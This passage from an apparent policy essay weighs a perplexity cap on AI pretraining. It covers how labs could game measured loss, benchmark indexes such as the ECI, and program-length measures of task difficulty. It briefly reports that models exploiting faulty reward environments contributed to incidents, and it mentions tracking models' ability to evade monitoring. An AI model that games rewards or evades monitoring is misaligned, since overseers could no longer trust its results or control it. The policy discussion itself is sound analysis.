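Kaplan's next objection is that a company could deliberately raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost, by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing one a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, however capable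 it is. An auditor would catch this, but subtler methods could be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

Finally, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the concern. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for rewarding the model. It has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly written rule may learn to do the same elsewhere.

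The evidence from draganover counts against this last objection, though the objection is plausible. If better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning, it has a safety drawback too. Which drawback is larger probably depends on how well companies can repair their environments and how much they rely on reading a model's reasoning.

Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. This seems like the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build one test set for all the companies, though it would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

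OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki's essay already lists four challenges: comparison between companies, progress outside pretraining, the unknown floor, and the weak connection to practical tests. It also proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan wants to track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those additions would fill gaps, but they bring back problems that perplexity avoids, because testers need tasks that are hard enough for the best models.

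Loss does have one clear advantage over computing power as a measure of a model's scale, because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the company uses no more computing power. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. A limit at 10²⁶ operations would have missed those models.

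### How much a cap would slow things down

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when perplexity stays the same. The study used perplexity and release date to predict the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without better pretraining.

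Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. The slowdown could be smaller than he estimates, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and computers into reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress there. It could also be larger, because reinforcement learning may run out of easy gains when the underlying model stops improving. Larsen and colleagues fear that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any person.

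They also worry about progress that companies discover but don't use. During a pause, researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain models. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They support the proposal even without that limit, because a delay gives people time to prepare and companies could improve the standard later. They add that the proposal needs a third party to judge compliance, and that Pachocki doesn't name one.

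### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models, so it includes the gains that perplexity misses. It uses Ho and colleagues' method to apply the ability and difficulty model to whole benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, explains that a model can get a score from any subset of the benchmarks.

This works because benchmarks overlap in the models they test. Suppose model A scores 30% on a medium test and model B scores 60%. In the simple formula, ability minus difficulty is log(P / (1 − P)), which gives −0.85 for A and 0.41 for B, so B is about 1.25 units more able. If B then scores 20% on a hard test, that test must be about 1.8 units harder than the medium one. The formula predicts that A, which has never taken the hard test, would score about 7% on it.

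A capability index can cover hundreds of models and benchmarks, and it assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores at once. The calculation uses no human scores, so the index can rank two systems that both outperform people on every task in it. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, much as they are for Elo ratings.

But the index can rank systems only if they fail some tasks. If a model gets every question right, an ability 10 units above the hardest test fits its results slightly better than 8, and 20 fits better still, so the estimate has no upper bound. Errors in the answer key, by contrast, cap the estimate. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, the formula puts a flawless model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, no matter how far its ability exceeds what the test requires.

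Evaluators therefore have to keep adding harder benchmarks, such as sets of unsolved problems, and test enough of the same models on both the new benchmarks and the old ones. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's figures, including those in Kaplan's table, aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. An error in a few of these connecting scores could shift a whole group of models up or down.

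The index and perplexity can show progress speeding up at different times. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the leading ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed then and fell steeply only in 2026. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning caused the earlier acceleration and pretraining contributed to the later one. A government that tracked only one of these measures would therefore have missed a major change.

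nostalgebraist also uses the index to question a popular explanation for Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, that AI agents are speeding up its research. Anthropic's scores show a single doubling in pace, like OpenAI's a year earlier, which could mean that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later. The index can't settle the matter, because it shows that a company sped up but not why.

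Evaluators can use both measures to tell new models apart. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's November internal model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2. But these improvements can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold for weapons or hacking, so evaluators would still need to test those abilities directly.

### Difficulty measured by computer programs

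The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of whichever models have taken it. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining difficulty through algorithmic information theory, which requires neither people nor current models. The theory measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

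A task's difficulty can also be measured by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does it. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of finding the right one by blind search. This scale resembles Romero and colleagues', but uses random programs in place of people. The level is the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance that n coin tosses produce a particular program, which is n. Unlike on the human scale, a task that no person can do still has a level, as long as some program can do it.

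Program length alone isn't enough, because it ignores running time. A short program can factorise any number by trying every possible divisor, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe on a number with several hundred digits. A common fix is to add the logarithm of the program's running time to its length.

Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for a task, which is the main weakness of using that program's length to measure difficulty. Any program that does the task gives an upper limit on its difficulty in bits, but a shorter program may exist. For an unsolved problem, evaluators usually don't have even a useful upper limit. The length also depends on the programming language, which matters most for small tasks.

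A high number also doesn't always mean that a task requires intelligence. A program needs about 33 bits to store a random ten-digit telephone number, and a model trained on the telephone book can reproduce it without reasoning. Evaluators would have to decide which facts to treat as already available to a system, and different choices would give different rankings.

In practice, the length of the best available compressed version of a text approximates the text's complexity by setting an upper limit on it. Language models are very good compressors, and a model's total loss on a text, converted to bits and added to the length of a program that can rebuild the model, is one such limit. Evaluators who applied the theory to text would therefore be measuring something close to perplexity again, and they still wouldn't know how far their result was above the text's true complexity.
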